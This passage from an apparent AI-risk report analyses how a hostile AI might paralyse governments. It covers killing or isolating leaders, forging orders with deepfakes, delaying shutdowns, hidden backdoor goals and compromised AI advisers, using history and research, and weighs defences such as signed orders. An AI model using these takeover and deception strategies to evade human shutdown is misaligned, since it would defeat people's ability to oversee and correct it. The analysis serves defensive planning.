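Ukraine has a similar gap. In ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), the country's chief sergeant praised disciplined initiative and warned against micromanagement. But earlier that year, a Ukrainian commander said in CEPA's *Ukraine's New Generals Battle the Old System* that he had to justify any extra artillery rounds with extensive paperwork. An army's doctrine is therefore weak evidence that it could fight without its leaders. How often its captains make real decisions in peacetime would be better evidence.

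### Normandy, 1944

In the early hours of 6 June 1944, about 13,000 American paratroopers jumped into Normandy. Cloud and anti-aircraft fire scattered them so widely that by the end of the day one division had only about 2,500 of its roughly 6,600 paratroopers working together. The commander of one of its companies, Thomas Meehan, died when his plane crashed. Lieutenant Richard Winters took over without knowing what had happened to him. Battalion headquarters told Winters that guns were firing from behind a hedgerow and left him to deal with them. He led about a dozen men in an attack that silenced four guns aimed at a landing beach.

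Winters's company had trained together for nearly two years, and the paratroopers had studied maps and models of the area, so they knew what the invasion needed. The paratroopers had more trouble holding places that needed more men. At La Fière, small groups crossed a causeway on the first day, but too few stayed on the far side to resist a counterattack. The Americans retook the causeway three days later, with heavy losses.

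The Germans were missing leaders that day too. Paratroopers killed Wilhelm Falley, who commanded a division in the area, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel was at home in Germany. But a more serious delay arose because two armoured divisions needed permission from Hitler's headquarters to join the battle. Hitler was asleep for part of the morning, and permission did not come until the afternoon. The army most closely associated with mission command therefore lost hours waiting for its leader's approval, although Allied aircraft would have made the divisions' journey dangerous anyway.

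### Ukraine and Russia in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its columns had orders to bypass resistance, so many Ukrainian units ended up behind Russian lines. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al.), a study for the British defence institute RUSI whose lead author is a Ukrainian general, found that these units needed no instructions from above because their immediate task was clear. The units had also spent eight years preparing to fight Russia.

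Most Russian units received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion. They knew where to go and by when, but not how this fitted into the overall plan. Zabrodskyi et al. think Russian officers failed to use their initiative because they knew too little about their commanders' intent, not because they lacked the ability.

Saving Kyiv took central command as well as local initiative. Within about a week, the high command sent special forces to the northern approach, called up reservists, and formed infantry battalions from cadets and their teachers, none of which an isolated tank crew could have done.

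Another common comparison is also ambiguous. The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s battlefield agility pays off in war with Russia* (2022) contrasts the freedom of Ukrainian platoon commanders with nine Russian attempts to cross the same river in one week, in which Russia lost about 80 vehicles and more than 400 men. Repeating a failed plan does suggest rigid command, but the US manual recommends tighter central control for operations such as river crossings, because many units must act together in a short time.

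Several Russian generals died in the first months of the war after going to the front to restore order. Experts quoted in *Why Russian generals keep getting killed in Ukraine* (Schogol, 2022) said that Russia had few experienced sergeants and made decisions centrally, so generals who distrusted their subordinates had to supervise them in person.

Centralized command can make leaders both easier to kill and harder to do without. Russia at first had no overall commander for its invasion of Ukraine because Vladimir Putin was reluctant to appoint one. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks this disorganized the command and encouraged factions (ISW, 2023).

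### Rulers who fear their own officers

A general who can act without orders can also act against the ruler. In *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that authoritarian regimes facing serious coup threats tend to adopt practices that waste their military power. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) describes such practices, including punishing capable officers, restricting exercises, centralizing command and preventing units from sharing information. Officers who seldom talk to each other will find it hard to plot a coup, but also hard to organize a defence if the ruler dies.

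Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s shows that an army can improve under the same ruler when he loosens his control. Saddam Hussein kept tight control of his army for years, and in February 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula. He then gave his generals more freedom and allowed more realistic training, and in April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in less than two days. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats he faced. Iraq's chemical weapons and Iran's exhaustion also helped Iraq.

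Joseph Stalin went much further than Saddam. In 1937 and 1938 he removed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and most of its senior generals, and had many of them shot. Roughly 35,000 officers lost their posts, but the army later reinstated about a third of them. In the Winter War against Finland in 1939 and 1940, about 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing, roughly five times the Finnish total. When Germany invaded in June 1941, some Soviet commanders waited for permission to return fire because Moscow had warned them not to respond to provocations.

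The purge probably contributed to these disasters, but historians disagree about how much. The army more than tripled in size between 1938 and 1941, so it would have been short of experienced officers anyway. The purged army also won a major battle against Japan in August 1939, when Georgy Zhukov had time to prepare and open country for his tanks. The purge also differed from an enemy's attack because it taught the survivors that their own government might kill them for a mistake. After that, new generals may take years to feel safe using their own judgment, even if the army promotes them quickly.

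Stalin freed commanders from sharing authority with political officers in October 1942, more than a year into the war. Saddam took more than five years to loosen his control. A government facing a hostile AI might have only days. It would also have a reason to hesitate, because if every colonel could act alone, the AI could cause serious harm by deceiving or recruiting just one of them.

### The costs of acting alone

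Sensible local decisions can add up to a bad result. In September 1914, two German armies advancing on Paris had poor contact with their headquarters in Luxembourg. One turned to meet a French attack on its flank, and a gap of roughly 50 kilometres opened between them. French and British troops moved into the gap, and the Germans retreated.

Ukraine's air defences had a similar problem on the first day of the 2022 invasion. Most of the mobile units survived, but they were moving or out of contact, and for about 24 hours they could not fight as one system. According to Zabrodskyi et al., Ukraine shot down 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles in the first phase of the war, compared with 40 to 60 percent in the second. Part of the difference arose because Russia had destroyed fixed sites.

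Neighbouring units may also withhold information from each other. The Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi's flawed, unfinished corps system key for Ukraine's front-line stability* (2026) describes Ukrainian commanders who did not report lost positions because they feared punishment or an order to retake them, so the next brigade could find Russian soldiers behind it. For most of the war, brigades had only temporary headquarters above them, and generals in the capital sometimes gave orders about a single platoon. In 2025 Ukraine began grouping its brigades into permanent corps, with mixed results, though the best corps have coordinated defences and counterattacks well. This is a reason to protect the middle of a chain of command, which can keep several units working together when the top is gone.

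Local commanders acting on their own initiative cannot easily move resources between fronts. About half of Ukraine's combat brigades were in the eastern Donbas region when Russia attacked Kyiv. Only the high command could decide whether to move them, and Russian attacks kept them there.

Isolated soldiers may also fight on after their leaders want to stop. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders not to surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks and kept fighting until March 1974, when his former commander flew in and told him to stop. By then he and his companions had killed about 30 islanders. Soldiers with standing orders to attack data centres could similarly keep attacking after a government had regained control of an AI and needed the machines intact.

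### Resisting an AI without orders

Mission command works best when each local success is useful on its own, as it was for Winters in Normandy. People defending a power station or disabling a facility they have already identified can do some good even if no one else acts. Iran's mosaic defence relies on the same principle.

Some plans against an AI would need everyone to act. Suppose 20 teams in different countries lose contact, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of correctly judging that the time has come. On average, 18 will act, which is excellent if each team's action helps on its own. If the plan fails unless all 20 act, it has only a 12 percent chance of success. If any 16 are enough, the chance rises to about 96 percent, so planners who expect to lose contact should include spare teams. They can also set a time to act in advance, such as noon on the second day of silence,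 though an AI could disrupt this by cutting off some teams earlier than others.

Agreeing on who the enemy is may be harder. According to the US manual, decentralized action cannot be effective without a shared understanding of the situation, and that understanding fades unless people keep communicating. Ukrainian crews could see Russian tanks, but engineers in different countries might each see an AI system that appeared to be working normally, and disagree about whether the danger came from that system, the company running it or a foreign government. If they all acted on their own initiative, some might shut down systems that others were relying on to fight back.

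Shared digital tools can help people reach the same understanding. Zabrodskyi et al. report that Ukrainian mapping software cut artillery units' deployment time by 80 percent. The U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026) describes a command system that combines software, data and communications to give commanders information in real time. Tools like these let junior officers see much more of a battle than Moltke's could.

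A shared AI adviser can also make supposedly independent judgments fail together. If all 20 teams follow the same adviser, and it is right 90 percent of the time, as each team is on its own, the chance that all 20 act rises from 12 percent to 90 percent. If the hostile AI controls the adviser, that chance may fall to zero. Officers in Forethought's coup scenario similarly do nothing because they all trust the same compromised system.

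There is little direct evidence on whether AI advice makes officers worse at judging for themselves. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the people who write US Army manuals now use AI for research and drafting, with humans checking every line. In one case, an AI tool based a test question on an outdated manual, and the user caught the mistake only because they were an expert. A lieutenant who had always relied on such tools might have missed it. Armies could find out how serious this problem is by running exercises in which the tools fail or give wrong answers without warning.

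## Forged orders and faked leaders

When a general is killed, officers can fall back on what the general wanted, and succession laws, delegated powers and standing instructions protect the organization. Impersonating the general does not trigger those protections, because every post is still filled. An officer who takes a call from a fake general will probably do what the caller asks, so the organization keeps working but follows false instructions.

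Once people know that forgeries are going around, they may also stop trusting genuine orders. A hostile AI could gain by forging an order to stand down, or by spreading enough fakes that operators hesitate over a real shutdown order.

### A borrowed uniform and a borrowed emergency plan

On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record, put on a Prussian captain's uniform and took command of some soldiers he met in Berlin. About ten of them went with him by train to the nearby town of Köpenick, where they occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor. Voigt took 4,002 marks from the treasury and sent the mayor under guard to Berlin. The fraud was discovered there within hours because nobody was expecting a prisoner.

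The soldiers believed Voigt because he wore a uniform, and the town's officials believed him because soldiers were following him. Each person who obeyed him made him more convincing to the next, much as a coup gains support by appearing to have already won.

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 disguised their coup as Operation Valkyrie, a genuine plan for keeping order if Allied bombing or an uprising of forced labourers caused a breakdown at home. They rewrote the plan so that the home army would arrest the Nazi leadership once Hitler was dead. Their bomb went off at about 12:40 p.m. and only slightly injured him. From about 4 p.m. they sent out orders in the army's name anyway, announcing his death.

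Many units obeyed at first. In Berlin a guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer sealed off the government district, and in Paris soldiers arrested about 1,200 members of the SS and its security service. But the plotters had only partly cut off Hitler's headquarters, and commanders who telephoned it learned that he was alive. At about 7 p.m. the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, handed Remer a telephone. Hitler asked whether Remer recognized his voice, then told him to crush the revolt. Remer's battalion changed sides, and the coup in Berlin was over by about midnight.

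Remer thought he was serving the lawful government all evening, and he turned against the plotters once he learned that Hitler was alive. If Hitler's headquarters had stayed silent until morning, the false orders might have gone much further. Cutting leaders off and impersonating them is therefore more dangerous than doing either alone, because a leader who can still make calls can expose the forgery.

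### An unknown doctor on the telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment on how nurses respond to such calls. A man telephoned 22 nurses, claimed to be a doctor they had never met, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten". The drug was made up and harmless, but its label listed 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses were on their way to give it when an observer stopped them. Hofling also described the situation to other nurses, and nearly all said they would refuse, so an organization can't find out how its staff would react by asking them.

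Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. Nurses in their study were ordered to give too high a dose of Valium, a drug they knew, in the name of a doctor they also knew. They could talk to colleagues, and 16 of 18 refused. With so many changes, nobody can tell which mattered most, and nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the intervening years. But they plausibly refused because they could see the dose was wrong.

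Few grid operators have ever been ordered to black out a city, so they have little idea what a normal order would look like. Nurses were in a similar position in a 1966 experiment, when a caller posing as a doctor told them to give an overdose of Astroten, a drug they didn't know. Of the 22 nurses, 21 moved to comply. In a 1977 experiment that used Valium, a familiar drug, and let nurses consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 did. Exercises could make blackout orders more familiar to grid operators.

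### Synthetic leaders in war and diplomacy

Synthetic media (audio, images, video or text made by AI to pass as a real person's) give impostors much better disguises than Voigt's. Few cases of their use against governments are publicly known so far.

| Case | Reach | Time to exposure | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky "surrenders", March 2022 | A Ukrainian news channel and social media | Same day | No reported surrenders |
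| Putin "declares martial law", June 2023 | Television and radio in several Russian border regions | Same day, after about 40 minutes on one network | No reported mass flight |
| Fake Marco Rubio, June 2025 | At least five officials | About two weeks | No public evidence that it worked |
| False order to avoid shelters, Israel, June 2025 | Many phones, number unknown | Quickly | Unknown |
| Surrender appeals in Iran, February 2026 | An app with over 5 million downloads | Plainly hostile from the start | No large mutiny |
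| Fake shelter messages, Israel, March 2026 | Many phones, number unknown | Same day | Unknown |

Several circumstances made the Zelensky video easy to doubt. Two weeks earlier, the Ukrainian government had warned the public to expect a deepfake of Zelensky, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the video was unconvincing and that Zelensky could respond quickly. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reports that the news channel itself announced that hackers had inserted the message. Zelensky had also spent three weeks publicly refusing to give up, so a sudden surrender made little sense.

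People can no longer count on forgeries being crude. The other protections still exist, but the most important is a leader who is free to respond, and a hostile AI might silence that leader before sending a forgery.

The fake Putin had a more believable story. He announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian regions, and ordered martial law, general mobilization and evacuation. One of the hacked networks, Mir radio, said the intrusion lasted about 40 minutes, according to VOA (2023). The Kremlin denied the speech the same day, and regional authorities told residents there was "no reason for concern", as The Moscow Times (2023) reported. People in Belgorod could also look out of the window. (Ukraine did invade one of the three regions, Kursk, fourteen months later.)

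Faked private messages take longer to expose because few people see them. Someone posing as Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up an account in mid-June 2025 and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The State Department warned its embassies on 3 July. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that any recipient was fooled, though officials who had been would have little reason to say so. A few weeks earlier, an impostor had posed as the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Some recipients became suspicious when the caller asked things about Trump that Wiles would have known.

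The 2026 war with Iran included attempts to influence whole populations. *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* (Schneier, 2026) reports that on 28 February, soon after the first explosions, a hacked Iranian prayer app sent its users a burst of messages over half an hour, beginning with "Help has arrived". The next day the app carried surrender instructions for ordinary Revolutionary Guards (Fortune, 2026). The messages did not pose as orders from Iranian commanders, so they tested persuasion more than forgery.

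The Israeli cases come closer to forged orders. During the June 2025 war, messages imitating the Home Front Command, which runs Israel's civil defence, told people to stay out of bomb shelters because of a terrorist threat, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The authorities quickly identified the messages as fake, The Jerusalem Post reports, but anyone who obeyed could have died within minutes, before a correction reached them. *‘There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported’* (Klepper, 2026) reports that in March 2026 some Israelis fleeing a strike received messages that offered shelter information but led to spyware. Nobody has published a count of how many people obeyed either set of messages.

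### Why fraud works better

Criminals have had more success with the same technology. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. In November 2026 *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reported American charges over a scheme that used false voices and video. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes another call, joined by a fake prime minister of Singapore, that cost the victim 3.8 million US dollars.

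These cases are a biased sample, because failed frauds seldom make the news. Still, one difference from the political cases probably matters. An employee can make a routine-looking transfer alone and in private, while a national surrender needs thousands of people to act in public, and any of them can ask questions. Forged orders from an AI might therefore work better on a technician who can quietly restore a system's network access than on an army.

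### Telling a clone from a person

Remer trusted a voice, but people often can't tell a real voice from an AI clone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people and played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners thought they were hearing one person about 80 percent of the time. Another 300 listeners heard single recordings and judged whether each was AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

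The listeners did not know the speakers, but familiarity with a president's voice might not help a general detect a fake. In one experiment, people who knew a professor's voice correctly recognized a clone of it in only 37 percent of cases, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026).

Video is no safer. In September 2026, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues published a test in *DF26* using clips of people speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. Participants, mostly students at technical universities, spotted 52.6 percent of the AI-generated clips and recognized 76.0 percent of the real ones. They were therefore about twice as likely to label a fake clip fake as a real one, although Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6 percent as close to chance. But they spotted only 25.2 percent of the clips from the most convincing generator,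 about the same rate at which they mistook real clips for fakes. All the clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so a real video call would give people more clues.

Nine automatic detectors trained on older fakes performed poorly on the new videos, several no better than chance. Retraining one of them on a recent generator made it much better at detecting fakes from some other generators, but helped little with the rest. Audio detectors look stronger. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report 94.5 percent accuracy for theirs. But a hostile AI might well use a new speech generator, and the paper notes that such detectors often fail on generators they were not trained on.

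Most experiments also use short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out. An official who gets a strange order can consider whether it makes sense, which is how some people caught the fake Wiles. Context can also help the forger, as it did when Valkyrie's orders reached officers who had heard that day of an attack on Hitler.

### Real leaders taken for fakes

Müller and Choong's more worrying result is that people did worse than before at recognizing genuine speech. In their online game, 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real. Accuracy on fakes was 71.2 percent, barely changed from 72.9 percent in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real recordings had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. The new game used different recordings, which may explain some of the fall, and people playing a game about fakes are looking for them. But the fall is what one would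 expect if people had grown more suspicious.

In an emergency, that much suspicion would block many genuine orders. If operators received 1,000 spoken orders, 10 of them forged, and judged them as the 2026 players did, they would catch about 7 of the forgeries and reject about 355 genuine orders.

Doubt about genuine orders could also break a plan that needs many people. The 100 operators described earlier each needed more than 80 percent confidence that enough others would join a shutdown. If each of the others believes a genuine order 72.7 percent of the time, enough will almost certainly join. At 64.1 percent, the chance falls to about 85 percent, only slightly above what each operator needs.

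Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, met this kind of disbelief in March 2026. Rumours that Iran had killed him were already spreading when he gave a press conference on 12 March. Poor-quality copies of the broadcast seemed to show six fingers on one of his hands, and people called it an AI fake. On 15 March he posted a video from a café, holding up his hands so viewers could count his fingers. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip*, reports that this backfired when Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, sometimes called the real video a deepfake, and a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards published an article claiming to prove that it was one.

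Netanyahu posted another video the next day, and one with the American ambassador on the 17th. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, counted 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" in nine days, though some of these must have been jokes or denials. Some experts who examined the café video did not get clear results from their tools. Photographs taken by the café, and a match between its interior and older pictures, were more useful evidence.

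There is no sign that any Israeli minister or officer stopped obeying Netanyahu. They could meet him or speak to people who had. Iranian officials likewise act on letters from Mojtaba Khamenei without needing to see him on video. Public disbelief would matter more in a plan that relied on the public, or on engineers who had never met the person giving the order.

A rumour that a video was fake may have contributed to a coup attempt in Gabon. At the end of 2018 the government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had fallen ill in October and hardly appeared since. He looked stiff, and some opponents called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers seized the state radio station and said the speech had strengthened doubts about his ability to govern. Their coup failed within hours. Bongo had suffered a stroke, and later analysis of the video found no evidence of manipulation. His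 illness would have caused doubt anyway, so the rumour was at most part of the reason for the coup.

Such doubts predate the 2026 war. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching et al., 2023), a study of tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine, found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real footage fake.

### Checking an order, and the time it takes

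The simplest defence is to hang up and call back on a number already known to be correct. This would have stopped the Arup transfer, and the commanders who telephoned Hitler's headquarters in 1944 were making the same check. But it works only if the leader can answer, and it is slow when many people need to call. If 100 operators each need two minutes with the same official, the last one waits more than three hours.

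A code word or a private question is a faster way to check a caller's identity. In 2024 a Ferrari executive suspected that a caller was impersonating his chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This method works among people who know each other, but much less well for a successor who took office that morning or an official in another country.

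Armed forces often require two people to agree before a dangerous order takes effect. Suppose an officer accepts a forged order 30 percent of the time and a genuine one 90 percent of the time. Requiring two officers to accept an order independently cuts the success rate of forgeries to 9 percent, but it also raises the share of genuine orders that fail from 10 percent to 19 percent. The rule helps less if both officers listen to the same call and persuade each other.

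Digitally signed messages avoid most of the delay. The sender uses a secret key to attach a code to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that message. The check takes a fraction of a second, and all 100 operators can do it at once. Beforehand, though, governments have to issue keys to everyone who might give an order, including successors far down the line, and operators have to practise refusing unsigned orders, even from a voice they know.

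A digital signature proves only that someone used the signing key. It would not have helped the frontier commanders who refused to obey China's captured emperor, because he could have signed the orders himself while captive. An AI that controlled the president's devices might be able to sign orders without the president knowing. Keeping the key on a separate device that connects to nothing else would make this harder, but it would also make the president slower to reach.

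Governments can also warn people in advance, as Ukraine did, but warnings can make people trust real videos less. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a fictional official confess to taking a bribe and rated his guilt from −3 to +3. Without a warning, the average rating was 2.18 for the real video and 2.14 for a deepfake version. After a general reminder that deepfakes exist, the averages fell to 1.49 for the real video and 0.73 for the deepfake. Telling people that this particular video was fake did not cancel its effect. Their average was still 0.62, compared with −0.29 for people who could not hear the confession. The groups had only about 40 people each, and some participants may have treated the fake as part of the story.

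A narrow rule for spotting fake messages may damage trust in real ones less than a general warning would. In March 2026 the Home Front Command told Israelis that it never sends links to apps by text message, according to JNS. People could reject any text with an app link without doubting the sirens. A government preparing for an AI crisis could announce that it will never cancel a shutdown by telephone.

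An organization could also demand different levels of proof for different orders. An operator might disconnect a data centre for an hour after a single call, since a mistake would be easy to reverse, but require a signature and a second official before reconnecting it, since a hostile AI would usually gain more from forging an order to reconnect. The drawback is that people may reject a genuine order to stop, as Hiroo Onoda did on Lubang.

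## How decapitation by an AI would differ

Human attackers have usually struck one government at a time, relied on people who could be caught or change their minds, and hoped the remaining officials would give way. A hostile AI might have none of these limits. Some of the differences would change the two times in the vacancy formula, and others could paralyze a state while every post was still filled.

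### Many governments at once

Some countries have had help from an intact ally after losing leaders. American troops were stationed in South Korea when a bomb killed four of its ministers, and Britain supported the Polish underground. An AI that attacked many governments at once could remove this help. States with clear succession rules could still replace their leaders, but no ally would be free to lend troops, back a disputed successor or pass on a message.

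An AI might be able to run fifty operations at once, which would overwhelm any human staff, because it could divide the work among a very large number of copies of itself. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of human-level systems by 2030 if the systems used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, and that each might do a month's thinking in a day. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, estimated in 2022 that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

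But operations also need people or machines on the ground, and somebody may notice them. If preparations in each country have an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that they all stay secret is 86 percent for three countries, 36 percent for 20, and 8 percent for 50. One discovery could warn everyone else, so a wider attack is less likely to be a surprise.

These risks would not be independent if many governments relied on the same software. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. A flaw in the software could expose every government that used it, but one engineer who found it could also protect them all. Shared software therefore makes an attack more likely to succeed everywhere or nowhere.

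### Removing successors as they take office

An AI might also shorten the other time in the formula, which is how long each new leader survives on average. In June 2025 Israel attacked Ali Shadmani four days after killing the man he replaced. A faster attacker might need less than four days, and could keep up the attacks for longer.

John Clark Levin, who has written about how deadly an AI takeover would be, compares a society under attack to hospitals in a pandemic. Hospitals keep deaths low until they are full, and then deaths jump. Succession could fail in the same way. The vacancy formula applies only while successors remain, and the American line has 18 people. If each took over within an hour and lasted a day, the presidency would be vacant only about 4 percent of the time for almost three weeks. After that it would stay vacant unless Congress had chosen new leaders of its own.

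An AI's speed advantage may be smaller here than it seems, because thinking faster does much less to shorten a journey or get through a locked door than to speed up planning. Governments can also keep successors secret, as Iran did with one commander. An AI might still be able to read the messages that tell subordinates whom to obey, but a small group that met in person beforehand would avoid this problem.

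Letting any one of several officials order a shutdown may be a better defence, because the AI would have to keep all their posts empty at once.

### Isolation and impersonation together

An AI can use forgery to delay the effective replacement of a leader without killing anyone else. A vice president may take the oath within an hour, but if people suspect her orders are forged, it may be days before anyone trusts them.

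The plotters of July 1944 failed partly because they could not keep Hitler's headquarters silent while they issued false orders. An AI might silence a president and fake several convincing successors within the same hour. Grid operators might then hear five voices claiming to be the acting president, only one of them genuine. If they judged voices as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game, a voice they accepted as real would be genuine only about 36 percent of the time, and few operators would black out a city on an order that uncertain.

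Digital signatures would solve most of the problem of forged orders if governments had issued the keys beforehand. Isolating a leader also makes impersonation harder, because forged orders need a working network. An AI that shut down the network to isolate a president could no longer send forged orders over it, and might lose contact with its own copies. To isolate and impersonate at once, it would have to block some messages and let others through, on many systems, without alerting the people who run them.

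The combination is a greater danger to plans that several countries must carry out together than to a single government's decisions, because engineers in another country can't check in person whether the president is there, as officials in the same building can.

### AI inside the chain of command

An AI could paralyze a government without killing or removing any of its officials. In one of Forethought's coup scenarios, for example, the officers do nothing because they trust a compromised AI adviser.

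Chin and colleagues break control down into three steps that anyone pursuing a goal must repeat: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Each step can fail separately. Reports may be distorted, leaders may be unable to decide, and subordinates may act at the wrong time. An AI that summarized a ministry's reports, drafted its options and passed on its orders could interfere with every step.

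Forethought also worries about AI replacing soldiers and officials. Even dictators now depend on these people, who can refuse to obey. In Venezuela in 2002, a paratroop commander's refusal to recognize the plotters' president helped to defeat the coup. If AI systems replaced most soldiers and civil servants, fewer people could refuse orders, and strikes would lose much of their force. A whole AI workforce might also descend from a few systems, so a hidden loyalty in those few could spread to the rest. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until a particular trigger appears.

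Some evidence suggests that officers can come to rely on AI while remaining formally in charge. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts made their own checks. If the officers' account is right, human approval may add little scrutiny when people are under pressure. The case does not show that an AI could run such a campaign by itself, because people built the system, gave it data and acted on its output.

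Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would also make it harder for one hostile system to paralyze a government. They protect less if systems from different providers share an aim.

### Would AIs act as one?

Matthew Barnett, who criticized Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors, doubts that AIs would unite against people. Power is spread unequally among individuals, companies and countries, but one of them rarely holds more than 80 percent of it. AIs with different training would probably have different goals, and even copies of one model might each act in their own interest. Barnett also thinks a coalition strong enough to take over might do better by trading within the law, because war is wasteful and risky. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in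 the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent.

If he is right, an AI that removed a government's leaders would still face other AIs with reasons to oppose it, and one of them might have warned the government. People could encourage such warnings by offering rewards. They can back their promises with courts and contracts, while an AI planning to overthrow the law would struggle to convince its partners that it would keep its word.

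The reply is that AIs much more capable than people would probably find ways to communicate and to protect their shares of the gains. People might never make a good enough offer, or might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Either side could also start a conflict alone. An AI might expect its advantage over people to be temporary, because companies are trying to build safer systems that would replace it. It would then have little time to negotiate and a strong reason to attack by surprise. This reply makes decapitation more plausible, since even a short paralysis is most useful to an attacker in a hurry.

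### Delay instead of surrender

A hostile AI may only need to delay resistance, not find a successor who will surrender. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. They also argue that systems far below superintelligence could cause this.

How much an AI gains from a delay depends on what else is happening. Let H be the number of days people need to organize a shutdown once they recognize the danger, and A the number of days the AI needs to put itself beyond their reach. If an attack on leaders adds D days of paralysis, it changes the result only when

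H < A < H + D

If H is five days and D is three, the attack changes the outcome only if the AI needs between five and eight days. An AI that needs four days would have won anyway, and one that needs thirty will probably still lose, after the attack has shown everyone that it is hostile.

The formula assumes that people already know about the danger. If they would otherwise have noticed nothing for a month, killing a president might delay their response by three days but alert them thirty days sooner. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time for a similar reason, much as rebels often avoid small, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to win. People who watch only for an open attack may therefore miss the more likely danger that leaders slowly lose the ability to learn what is happening or get their orders carried out.

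But an AI may not calculate this carefully. Levin points out that when today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a confused or openly malicious persona. A system like that might attack at a time that didn't serve even its own goals.

### Whether the first strike would matter

Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of American and Chinese industry, builds a vast robot workforce and kills nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the rest of the world would be using AI too, for example to defend itself against disease, hacking and manipulation. He also thought local authorities might keep control of their own physical security, so that no single AI commanded all of it.

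Kokotajlo agreed that good defences could stop a single strike from winning the war at once, but said they would not stop Consensus-1 from winning it later. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still have to fight the robots and drones of the world's two largest economies. Others who share his view add that the American government is unlikely to divide its robots among independent forces, because that would slow it down in a race with China.

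On this view, factories matter more than leaders, and decapitation would add little once the robots existed. Karnofsky similarly thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being much smarter than people if they had enough copies and resources, and he doesn't mention any special need to kill leaders first.

But both arguments assume the AI already has its army or resources. Karnofsky acknowledges that until hostile AIs had somewhere safe to run, people could greatly reduce their number by shutting down the sites that held most of their servers. Governments would also have to permit the robot factories. In those earlier months, human leaders can still prevent the later war, so losing them would matter much more. Decapitation is therefore most useful to an AI of intermediate strength, which can carry out the attack but could not win an open war.

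Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* reaches a similar conclusion about killing in general. A weaker AI is likely to kill a larger share of the population, because it would otherwise be less sure of winning. A takeover could require killing anywhere from almost nobody to most people, and sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a time. Redwood Research guesses that about half of all people would die, including deaths after the takeover.

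Levin's figure is about 89 percent. He thinks people would mount a desperate resistance once they saw what was coming, and would either defeat the AI early or provoke it into killing everyone. Both numbers are personal guesses. Levin also assumes that armies, hospitals and power grids would still work together, which a successful decapitation might prevent.

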